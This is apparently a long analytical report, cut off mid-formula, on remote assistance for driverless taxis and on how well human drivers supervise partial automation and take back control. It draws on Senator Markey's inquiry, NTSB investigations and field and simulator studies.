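Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool for a car that has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A trained agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo said in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training. A person who decides when the car moves and at what angle is doing something close to driving, even at that speed, so remote assistance and remote driving are less distinct than the companies suggest.

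### How many cars per assistant

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time on 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent. If agents earned a driver's wage, they would cost almost 98% less than putting a driver in every car. Each agent would have fewer cars to help at quiet hours, when part of the fleet is parked.

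The same figures limit how much remote attention a ride can receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 106 seconds for each of 400,000 rides. The real average must be lower, because this calculation assumes the agents are never idle and do nothing between rides. That is too little time for agents to be secretly steering every taxi. The average doesn't show how often agents help, because 100 seconds could cover one long request or ten short ones.

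The fleet had grown to more than 3,800 vehicles by September 2026, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*. Jalopnik repeats February's count of 70 agents on duty, which would mean about 54 vehicles per agent, but Waymo may have hired more since then. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports roughly 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone that September, close to Waymo's national total in February. Waymo says its cars need less help per mile as they improve, so the number of agents need not grow as fast as the number of rides.

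Other people now do the jobs that taxi drivers used to do unnoticed. According to Jalopnik, each Waymo depot has about 70 workers who park, charge and clean the cars. That equals the number of remote agents on duty across the whole company. The Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026) reports that operators pay gig workers to close doors passengers leave open.

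Tesla may have kept people even closer to its cars. Elon Musk claimed in January 2026 that Tesla's taxis in Austin were driving with no safety monitor inside. Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* cites a report that Tesla appeared to have employees following the taxis in another car for the whole trip. If so, each of those rides used at least as much human labour as an ordinary taxi ride.

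### What Senator Markey found

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox to find out how much they depend on remote help. His office published the findings at the end of March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

Waymo said it withheld the figures because they would show competitors how its engineering was progressing, and that the raw number of requests isn't "material" because the cars resolve most of them alone. Tesla also cited trade secrets, and Nuro added security concerns. May Mobility argued that the numbers could mislead because companies measure requests differently. Motional instead reported that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. These percentages don't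 show whether the total number of requests rose or fell.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor quoted by Futurism, thinks the companies keep quiet because the truth would show "how not-capable these systems really are".

May Mobility has a point, since a car that asks whenever it is slightly unsure would look worse than one that guesses. But that is a reason to publish more detail rather than none, including how often the advice was wrong and how long cars stood in traffic waiting for it.

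The companies were more open about latency, the time a message takes to travel between the car and the remote worker. The table gives the one-way figures in Markey's report.

| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140, and 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 for US staff, 250 for staff abroad |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 back |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
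| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed |

Markey's office argues that every millisecond may count when a car needs guidance in a dangerous situation. The companies reply that their cars avoid collisions without waiting for advice, and they seem to be right about this. An agent needs seconds to understand a scene and answer, so an extra tenth of a second on the network makes little difference to a car that is standing still. Markey's office has a stronger point about the connection failing completely, because the car then has to find a safe place to stop without guidance.

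Waymo was the only company with remote assistants overseas. About half of its agents work in the Philippines. They must hold a Philippine driving licence but not an American one, which Markey considers an unprecedented risk. Waymo answers that it teaches these agents the road rules where its cars drive, tests them on each type of task and sends the most complex cases to its American team.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said in a statement published with the report that the senator had asked NHTSA to investigate and was working on legislation. In July, NHTSA invited public comment on new federal guidance that will cover remote assistance and other subjects, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

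### A wrong answer in Austin

All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, which in Texas means drivers must stop. An empty Waymo coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

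The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

The car was right to stop and request help, but the person gave the wrong answer. The car's ability to reject advice didn't help, probably for two reasons. First, checking whether a suggested path is safe works best against physical hazards, such as a cyclist about to enter it, and this path may have been clear even though the law forbade the car to use it. Second, the car had requested help because its reading of the signals was uncertain, and a machine that needs a person to answer a question is poorly equipped to detect a wrong answer.

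Markey's office asks whether the agent held an American licence or had seen an outdated picture. The agent was in Michigan, so moving Waymo's overseas jobs to the United States would not have prevented this mistake. The NTSB had not established the cause when it published these preliminary findings in March.

The remote agent's mistake is part of a larger problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025, but most of the violations came after it said the fix was complete. In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March.

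Waymo could also have restricted where and when its cars drove. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the school district asked the company to stay off the roads while school buses were running, but Waymo refused. What he calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation suggests that Waymo's cars broke the school-bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers do.

### When a whole city asks at once

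A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a different weakness. It affected nearly a third of the city and left traffic lights dark along major roads. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests spiked, the agents fell behind, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed. Waymo then suspended the service, had the cars park and brought them back to its depots in waves.

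The Los Angeles Times reports that more than 60 robotaxis had to be moved out of the way and that some had blocked emergency crews. Smith noticed that some were blocking others, so the order in which staff dealt with them may also have mattered.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly such a queue can grow. Suppose 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. On a normal day the cars send 50 requests a minute, and almost none of them wait. In a power cut, 1,000 cars each send a request every five minutes, which makes 200 a minute, four times the normal level. The queue now grows by 60 every minute. After half an hour, 1,800 requests are waiting, and a new one will take about 13 minutes to reach an agent, which is longer than many taxi rides.

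A small group of people can look after thousands of cars only if the cars need help at different times. An ordinary driver is a very inefficient backup, since she spends nearly all her time on a car that needs little from her. But when traffic signals go dark across a city, a thousand cars with drivers have a thousand people to deal with the problem. Removing the driver saves labour but also removes the city's spare capacity in an emergency.

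Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having trouble. Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith suggested that the network might have gone down, that the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo might have had a poor system for handling more requests than its staff could answer. Waymo's account fits the third suggestion.

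The network is still a concern. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could get in the way after an earthquake, flood or fire. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman says regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

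Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This addresses the cause better than hiring more agents would, because the cars send fewer requests for agents to answer. But Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution, and each one it removes leaves the decision entirely to the car. In the next emergency, cars may also need help with a situation that Waymo's engineers haven't anticipated.

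### What a passenger can do without a steering wheel

A passenger in a driverless taxi can read, work or sleep. She chooses the destination, can usually ask the car to pull over, and can talk to a remote worker. If the car has no steering wheel or pedals, she can't swerve around a hazard only she has seen, brake harder than the software does, or move the car out of an ambulance's way.

American regulators are making such cars easier to sell. In July 2026 NHTSA allowed Zoox, which Amazon owns, to put up to 2,500 of its robotaxis a year into commercial service for two years. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that the brake pedal may be the next control removed. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, argues that it makes no sense to require manual controls in a vehicle that nobody will drive.

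He is probably right about the passenger. She may be blind, drunk, asleep or twelve years old, and even a good driver who grabbed the wheel mid-manoeuvre might make things worse. A nurse going home after a night shift can sleep on the way, but she has to wake up when the car arrives. If a remote assistant can't wake a passenger through the speakers, they often have to call 911. Austin's emergency services recorded 99 calls about sleeping passengers in Waymo's first nine months there. Only about 3% of such calls end with a trip to hospital, and a taxi driver could have resolved most of them by shaking the passenger's shoulder.

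The case is weaker for people outside the car. In the same month as the Zoox approval, NHTSA warned companies of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. Morrison told Stillman that crews do not bring extra people to an emergency to drive such cars away. DeMattia, in *Feds Are Looking to Remove a Major Roadblock for Driverless Robotaxis*, replies that a steering wheel would be very useful for moving them. A firefighter can get into a car with a wheel and drive it out of the way, if the company has made manual control possible. Without a wheel, the crew must wait for the car to move itself, for a tow truck, or for a remote driver with a working connection.

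## Can people keep watch over a machine that rarely fails?

Google gave up on supervised driving after filming its own employees, but most carmakers still sell it and assume that owners will watch the road. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people keep watch, at first with dials and screens. In the past decade, researchers have also filmed volunteers using Level 2 systems for weeks at a time.

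### Bainbridge's argument

An operator who only has to check that a plant's automatic controls are working, and call a supervisor if they aren't, seems to have an easy job. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that it is an impossible one. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on something where very little happens for more than about half an hour.
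2. The plant therefore can't rely on the operator to spot a rare fault, and needs an automatic alarm with a sound.
3. Somebody then has to notice if the alarm itself fails. The operator probably won't, because people stop checking equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time.
4. Forcing the operator to pay attention doesn't solve this. Plants used to make operators write readings in a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
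5. Even an attentive operator can't check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it works faster and takes more into account. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and the company may have installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

Cars now have the problem described in the third step, as in the Tesla crashes where the warning about glare or fog came late or not at all.

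The fifth step is weaker on the road. A driver doesn't need to follow the software's calculations to know that the car should brake for a stationary lorry. But she can't see whether the car has detected the lorry, so she may wait to see if it brakes. If the car normally starts braking 100 metres away and she is travelling at 30 metres a second, she discovers that it has failed to brake just over three seconds before she would hit the lorry.

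Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the problem is too big to control. Lane-centring software might hide a slow puncture this way, correcting the pull to one side so smoothly that the driver feels nothing.

### What the laboratory experiments found

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, whom the Royal Air Force had asked to study lapses among radar operators. He built a plain clock face with one pointer that moved in small, regular steps. Now and then it jumped twice the usual distance, and the observer had to respond. The test lasted two hours. Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour, and then more slowly until the end.

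Mackworth's observers still caught most of the jumps, so "impossible" overstates the effect. But the jumps came many times an hour, while a driver may go months before her car makes a dangerous mistake. She has more to look at than a pointer, though most of what she sees on a motorway has nothing to do with whether the software is about to fail.

Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues studied a different problem, automation complacency, which means checking a machine less than its real failure rate warrants because it has worked well so far. In the best-known experiment, by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 40 people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for faults, and they had to catch the faults it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between high and low every ten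 minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, the people using the system whose reliability stayed constant were much worse at catching its misses. When monitoring was their only task, people caught the misses very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. So they could watch the system, but watched it less when they had other work and it behaved predictably.

This experiment may overstate how well a Level 2 driver will monitor her car. Monitoring is officially her only task, but she also has a phone, a navigation screen and perhaps food to distract her. Failures were also far more frequent in the simulator than in a modern car, which gave people more reason to keep checking.

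### Why attention fades

Psychologists disagree about why vigilance declines. One explanation is that watching provides too little stimulation, so people become drowsy or respond mechanically. Mackworth found that a telephone call during the test could restore an observer's performance. This fits the explanation, because a call provides stimulation but little rest.

A rival explanation is that watching is hard work. Staying ready for a rare signal uses up mental resources faster than the person can replace them, so performance falls even though the task looks easy. On this view, the best remedy is a break, and an extra task to relieve boredom would make performance worse.

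Others blame mind-wandering. In their view, the person still has enough attention to watch, but gradually turns it to her own concerns. Some researchers combine the last two ideas and suggest that people tire in their ability to keep bringing their thoughts back to the task.

An experiment on real roads gives some support to the idea that supervising takes effort. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) measured workload with a detection response task, in which people respond to a small signal every few seconds while driving. Slower responses indicate a higher workload. Workload was higher with Level 2 automation than without it. The foundation suggests that drivers may have been paying more attention to their surroundings than when they drove by hand.

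That would support carmakers' claims about safety, but not their claims about relaxation. But a slow response shows only that the driver's mind is busy, possibly with something other than supervising the car. The drivers also knew that researchers were testing them. They may have been supervising conscientiously and finding it tiring, in which case they might do less of it on an ordinary commute.

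### A month with a Volvo

IIHS and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent a Volvo S90 to volunteers near Boston for four weeks each and filmed them. The car's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead. Drivers were supposed to keep their hands on the wheel.

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) analysed the first ten drivers. After a month with Pilot Assist, they were more than 3 times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These corrected figures come from a note added to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) after the researchers found errors and recoded their video.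 The article originally reported "twice" and "12 times".

The second figure may not mean what the note claims. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same ten people along with 19 others. In the last two weeks, the odds of hands-off driving were 17.4 times as high with Pilot Assist as with manual driving. With Pilot Assist, those odds were about 9.6 times as high in the last two weeks as in the first two, and the share of time with both hands off rose from 0.5% to 6.2%. Distraction rose by a factor of 3.28, but the 95% interval, from 0.96 to 11.2, just includes no change.

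The larger sample falls into three groups because Volvo updated the software twice during the study. The table shows the share of motorway time drivers spent on distractions that used their eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or handling a phone.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
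| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

At first, groups A and B did fewer other things while using Pilot Assist than while driving by hand, apparently out of caution with an unfamiliar machine. By the second fortnight, they did more other things with it than without it. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start.

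Group B's 24.7% is uncertain because, as the last column shows, it comes from only 36 minutes of driving by ten people. That amounts to about nine minutes of distraction, nearly all of it eating, grooming and similar activities, so a couple of long meals could account for it. Group C's result is firmer because it rests on about 26 hours of Pilot Assist use over the month. These drivers spent more time on motorways, and *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) suggests that seeing the system mostly where it works well may have led them to relax sooner.

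Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on, and some may have done so because they wanted to eat, so the study can't establish that the system caused all the extra distraction. But the system needs a driver to supervise it, so the fact that drivers were distracted a third of the time matters more than the reason.

### Drivers learn the timing of the alerts

A companion study, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), followed 14 people who had never used partial automation before as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At that time, Tesla's Autopilot measured attention only by the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, and a driver who ignored every reminder could not use it again for the rest of the trip.

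The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), they usually nudged the wheel within about three seconds, and only 72 reminders escalated. Sixteen ended in a lockout, 12 of them with the same driver.

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26% while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the warnings escalated, and around the alerts they spent more time looking away, doing other things and keeping both hands off the wheel.

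About half of the reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough for the sensor to detect, so the number of reminders is a poor measure of inattention. The video is better evidence, but the researchers examined only the alerts and the ten seconds before and after each one, so it is unknown what drivers did during the long stretches in between.

### Larger studies

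Ten or 14 people are too few to represent drivers in general, and later work has used bigger samples. In *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) combined four sets of recordings from everyday driving. Drivers took up other tasks more often, and spent a larger share of their time on them, when Level 2 was on than when it was available but off. This is more useful than a comparison with owners of other cars, because all the drivers had the system.

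Using data from Mercedes-Benz cars, Ebel, Berger, Lingenfelder and a colleague found that drivers' average glance at the touchscreen was 12% longer at Level 1 than in manual driving, and 20% longer at Level 2. Automation had a larger effect than speed or the curve of the road. At Level 2, a driver whose glances normally last one second would look away for 1.2 seconds, which at 30 metres a second means another six metres of road. The change per glance is small, but drivers using Level 2 were also more likely to use the screen.

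*Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) tries to explain such behaviour with a model of how people divide their glances between the road and another task. The researchers compared its predictions with a year of data from more than 100 Mercedes test vehicles, some of which employees used for commuting. If the model is right, drivers look away longer with automation because the car is keeping its lane and they have less to gain from looking up, not simply because they are careless. But staying in the lane is only part of what they must watch for. Some of the data had appeared in earlier studies, so it is not a fully independent check. A carmaker's employees may also know the system's limits better than its customers do.

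The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a project with the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute that may provide a better test. The project draws on recordings of over 230 drivers, each for up to 18 months, and will examine whether people switch the automation on because they plan to do something distracting or feel sleepy. The foundation notes that most earlier research used the first versions of these systems, sometimes with drivers who were new to the car.

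### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

Glances away from the road are usually harmless, but NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) describes two fatal crashes to which they probably contributed. Each involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E on a motorway at night, with BlueCruise steering and the driver's hands free.

On 24 February 2024, in San Antonio, Texas, a Ford travelling at about 75 miles an hour hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another Ford hit two stationary cars at about 72 miles an hour in a 45-mile-an-hour work zone, killing both drivers. In both crashes, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered before the impact.

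The NTSB concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the automation. The San Antonio driver was probably looking at the navigation system. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone, so she might well have crashed in an ordinary car. Moments before each crash, another driver had swerved round the stationary vehicles. In Philadelphia, the driver who swerved then lost control and hit the barriers, so even a driver who saw the danger had little room to avoid it.

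Both crashes exposed weaknesses in how Ford checked drivers' attention. The system counted drivers as distracted only after they had looked away continuously for more than five seconds. In five seconds, a car at 72 miles an hour travels about 160 metres. A brief glance at the road reset the timer, so the San Antonio driver could look away repeatedly. The camera also couldn't distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

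The drivers may not have known how much depended on them. Above 65 miles an hour, Ford's adaptive cruise control ignores vehicles that its sensors haven't detected moving, because Ford didn't want the car to brake for signs and bridges. The owner's manual warns of limits in general but doesn't mention this one. Ford also told investigators that it wouldn't expect emergency braking of that generation to react with confidence to a stationary car in such conditions. So the drivers were the only protection against hitting a stopped car at those speeds, although their earlier trips had given them reason to think otherwise.

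Two crashes and 43 videos of Tesla drivers who appear to be asleep can't show how often this happens. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that 17 of the videos were from that year. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited the videos in a September letter to the US transportation secretary and asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's checks on drivers in hats or sunglasses. People also fall asleep in ordinary cars, but those cars soon leave their lanes, so there is little time to film the driver.

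### When a better machine is no safer

A less attentive driver can cancel out the gain from better software, as the earlier example of Tesla's looser checks showed. The table also shows, using invented figures, how rarely a driver who covers 12,000 miles a year would see the software make a mistake.

| The car makes one dangerous error every | Errors the driver sees in a year | Share she misses | One unhandled error every |
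|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 12 | 1 in 50 | 50,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | about 1 | 1 in 5 | 50,000 miles |
| 10,000 miles | about 1 | 1 in 2 | 20,000 miles |
| 50,000 miles | about 1 every four years | All of them | 50,000 miles |

Suppose a driver's first car makes one mistake a month. She has good reason to watch it, and she misses only 1 mistake in 50. Her next car makes a tenth as many mistakes, but she has come to expect none and misses 1 in 5. She misses as many mistakes per year as before, so she is no safer. If she missed half, she would be less safe than in the first car.

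Nobody has shown that attention falls this steeply. A driver of the second car who still caught 49 out of 50 errors would miss one only every 500,000 miles. It is hard to find out which row describes real drivers, because researchers would need a million miles of driving to observe 100 errors from the second car. Over the 12,000 miles of the Tesla study, that car would be expected to make about one. Field studies therefore measure where drivers look and what they do with their hands, and we can only guess how many errors they would miss.

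The last row gives a target for removing the supervisor. A car that makes one dangerous error every 50,000 miles is as safe without a supervisor as the first car is with an attentive driver.

### Can training, tasks or cameras keep people attentive?

Training alone doesn't seem to keep people attentive. The volunteers in the Volvo and Tesla studies all had about 90 minutes of it, including a drive with a researcher. Groups A and B heard mainly about the limits of Pilot Assist and were careful for about two weeks. Group C heard mainly about its benefits and was distracted from the beginning. Warnings may help for a while, but group C also had newer software and drove more, which could explain the difference. Paid supervisors can stop paying attention too, as one did before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

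Another idea is to give the person more to do, which keeps them busy but not necessarily attentive to the right thing. Bainbridge considered adding artificial signals to keep operators alert, but thought it would be a mistake to make the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. She also cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because people still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer.

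Leaving the driver a real part of the job is more promising. She described a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual, presumably to have something to do. In the Volvo, drivers who used adaptive cruise control alone still had to steer. In the final two weeks, their odds of distraction, compared with manual driving, were 40% lower in group A, twice as high in group B, and about the same in group C. So steering may help some drivers stay attentive, but not reliably.

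The strongest case is for cameras that track the driver's gaze, because the Tesla study shows that drivers respond when a car enforces its rules. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, concluded that escalating reminders are very effective at changing behaviour. The drivers learned to nudge the wheel because the reminders required it. A car that measured gaze well might teach them to look at the road instead. The NTSB wants Ford to build a system that adds up short distractions over time and recognises a phone in the driver's line of sight.

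Such a system should stop the kind of glancing that preceded the San Antonio crash. Drivers' minds could still wander, which no camera can yet detect reliably. Drivers would also lose much of the comfort that sells partial automation, since they would have to watch the road about as steadily as if they were steering. The Volvo and Tesla studies used cars that sensed only the driver's hands, so they can't show how people would behave after a year with a strict camera. The Virginia Tech recordings might show this if enough of the cars have one.

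## How fast and how well do people take back control?

A Level 3 driver is allowed to stop watching the road, but she has to take over when the car alerts her. A Level 2 driver whose mind has wandered also has to take over when needed, often without an alert. Researchers have measured how quickly people take over far more often than how well they drive afterward.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a woman is reading at 65 miles an hour, or about 29 metres a second, when her car issues a takeover request. She has to get through roughly six steps:

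1. She notices the signal and realises that the car wants her to drive.
2. She looks up and puts the book down.
3. She works out what is around her and why the car needs her.
4. She decides whether to brake, steer or carry on as before.
5. She presses a pedal or turns the wheel.
6. She steadies the car, correcting any swerve or overly hard braking, until it is following the path she wants.

These steps overlap. Her hands can reach the wheel while her eyes are still coming up from the page, because the movement is practised, the wheel is always in the same place, and she does not need to know anything about the traffic. Understanding the traffic takes longer because it requires several glances. One glance shows her where a car is, but she has to watch it for a moment to judge its speed, and she has to check a mirror to see whether the next lane is free. So for a second or two she may have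 her hands on the wheel and her eyes on the road without knowing how to steer.

Takeover time is usually measured from the request to the driver's first deliberate control action, the fifth step in the list. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* cites one common threshold for this action, a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10%, though a driver who jerks the wheel in fright also passes it.

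The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* warns that researchers don't always mean the same thing by "takeover time." *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* uses it for the time between the driver taking over and the collision, which starts when takeover time in the usual sense ends. Numbers from different papers are therefore not always comparable.

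### From two seconds to twenty-five

Most experiments on takeover time have put drivers in an emergency, according to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017). Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-emergency handovers. They tested 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 miles an hour, with and without a second task. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) adds that the requests to take control came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds in normal motorway traffic.

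According to Wang and Zhou's summary of the results, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, with a long tail of slow responses. Drivers doing another task were slower, and their times varied more.

The slowest times may reflect a lack of urgency as much as a lack of ability, because nothing was about to hit these drivers and they could finish what they were doing first. But they also knew that another request would come within a minute. Someone who has been reading for an hour wouldn't expect one and might be even slower.

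The largest summary of this research, a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, pools 129 studies. It found that takeover time depends on how long the driver has, how urgent the situation is, what else the driver is doing and what kind of alert the car gives. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that takeover times in the meta-analysis ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across 520 takeovers. The 520 are probably averages for groups of drivers, because 129 studies would contain far more than 520 individual takeovers. If so, individual drivers' times vary even more than that range.

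The table converts some of these times into distance.

| Time | What it represents | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 seconds | Fastest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment | 55 m |
| 2.72 seconds | Average reaction to a request, as cited in *Research on Takeover Safety* | 79 m |
| 7 seconds | Time that many experiments allow | 203 m |
| 10 seconds | Normal minimum under UN Regulation 157 before the car starts to stop itself | 291 m |
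| 19.79 seconds | Slowest figure in the meta-analysis | 575 m |
| 25.7 seconds | Slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment | 747 m |

A Level 3 car has to cover the whole distance safely without her, or stop.

### Why the slow drivers matter most

Designers most need to plan for the slowest drivers, and an average doesn't show how slow they are. Suppose that of 100 drivers, 90 take over in 3 seconds, nine in 8 seconds and one in 25 seconds. The average is 3.7 seconds, but one driver in 100 would still miss a 10-second limit. With 100,000 handovers a day, 1,000 cars a day would have to stop by themselves.

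The average can even improve while more drivers miss the limit. Suppose a louder alarm cuts the usual time from 3 seconds to 2, but confuses a second driver so badly that she also needs 25 seconds. The average falls to 3 seconds, but two drivers now miss the limit instead of one.

*Research on Takeover Safety* says the average of 2.72 seconds is generally considered the minimum a driver needs to regain control safely. This is a mistake, because many drivers need longer than the average. Neville Stanton told the University of Southampton that the challenge is "accommodating the full range of response times". Eriksson and Stanton wanted policymakers as well as carmakers to allow for differences between drivers and in the same driver from one occasion to the next.

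Real takeovers can look much faster. Liang and colleagues cite a study of 1,143 cases from four manufacturers in which takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The people in the study were probably test drivers, whose job was to be ready, so their times are a poor guide to how long an owner using a laptop would take.

### A fast takeover can be a bad one

A fast takeover can still be dangerous. A driver who brakes hard as soon as she hears an alarm has a short takeover time, but if the road ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind, her braking creates a danger. Researchers therefore also measure what the car does afterwards, including how hard it brakes, how sharply it turns and how short the time to collision becomes.

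*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026), a simulator experiment at Villanova University, found that the type of hazard affected participants' driving more than what else they were doing. Each participant encountered a pedestrian and a crash scene blocking the road, and faced each hazard with no other task, while holding a conversation, and while doing a memory task. Pedestrians led to longer and more variable manoeuvres, and crash scenes to faster and steadier ones.

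This is plausible, because a wreck stays where it is, while a pedestrian may walk on, stop or turn back. A quicker manoeuvre is therefore not always better, since a driver who waits to see what a pedestrian will do may be handling the situation well. Even if a car has passed a takeover test with stationary obstacles, its drivers may not cope with moving ones.

### What drivers do on real roads

Simulator experiments nearly always begin with a request to take over, while the driver of a Level 2 car usually has to decide for herself when to do so. *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation* noted that researchers had rarely examined how well drivers perform when they start a non-urgent takeover themselves. Wang and Zhou's study of November 2026 helps fill that gap with ADAS-TO, a dataset of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models.

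The recordings come from cars running openpilot, driver-assistance software that can either control a car or just record what the factory system does. The factory system was driving in about two-thirds of the clips. Each 20-second clip is centred on the moment the automation switches off and combines video of the road with data on speed, steering, pedals and the vehicle ahead.

About 60% of the takeovers were routine, because the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light or sign. Wang and Zhou excluded these and the unclear cases, leaving 6,206 takeovers in which the car stayed in its lane or followed another vehicle.

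Among takeovers with braking or steering, the driver acted before the system switched off in 65.6% of cases. The median lead across the whole group was 0.08 seconds, in which a car at 65 miles an hour travels about 2 metres, so this doesn't show that drivers saw trouble coming long before.

The safety results cover 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch. Wang and Zhou estimate that in about three-quarters of the closing conflicts, the car had stopped gaining or had regained its earlier margin within five seconds.

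It would be easy to conclude that people make things worse when they take over, but part of this result is arithmetic. Time to collision keeps falling until the driver brakes hard enough, and Wang and Zhou give the condition. With c for the closing speed, s for the gap and b for how quickly braking reduces the closing speed, the time to collision changes each second by

−1 + (s × b) ÷ c²

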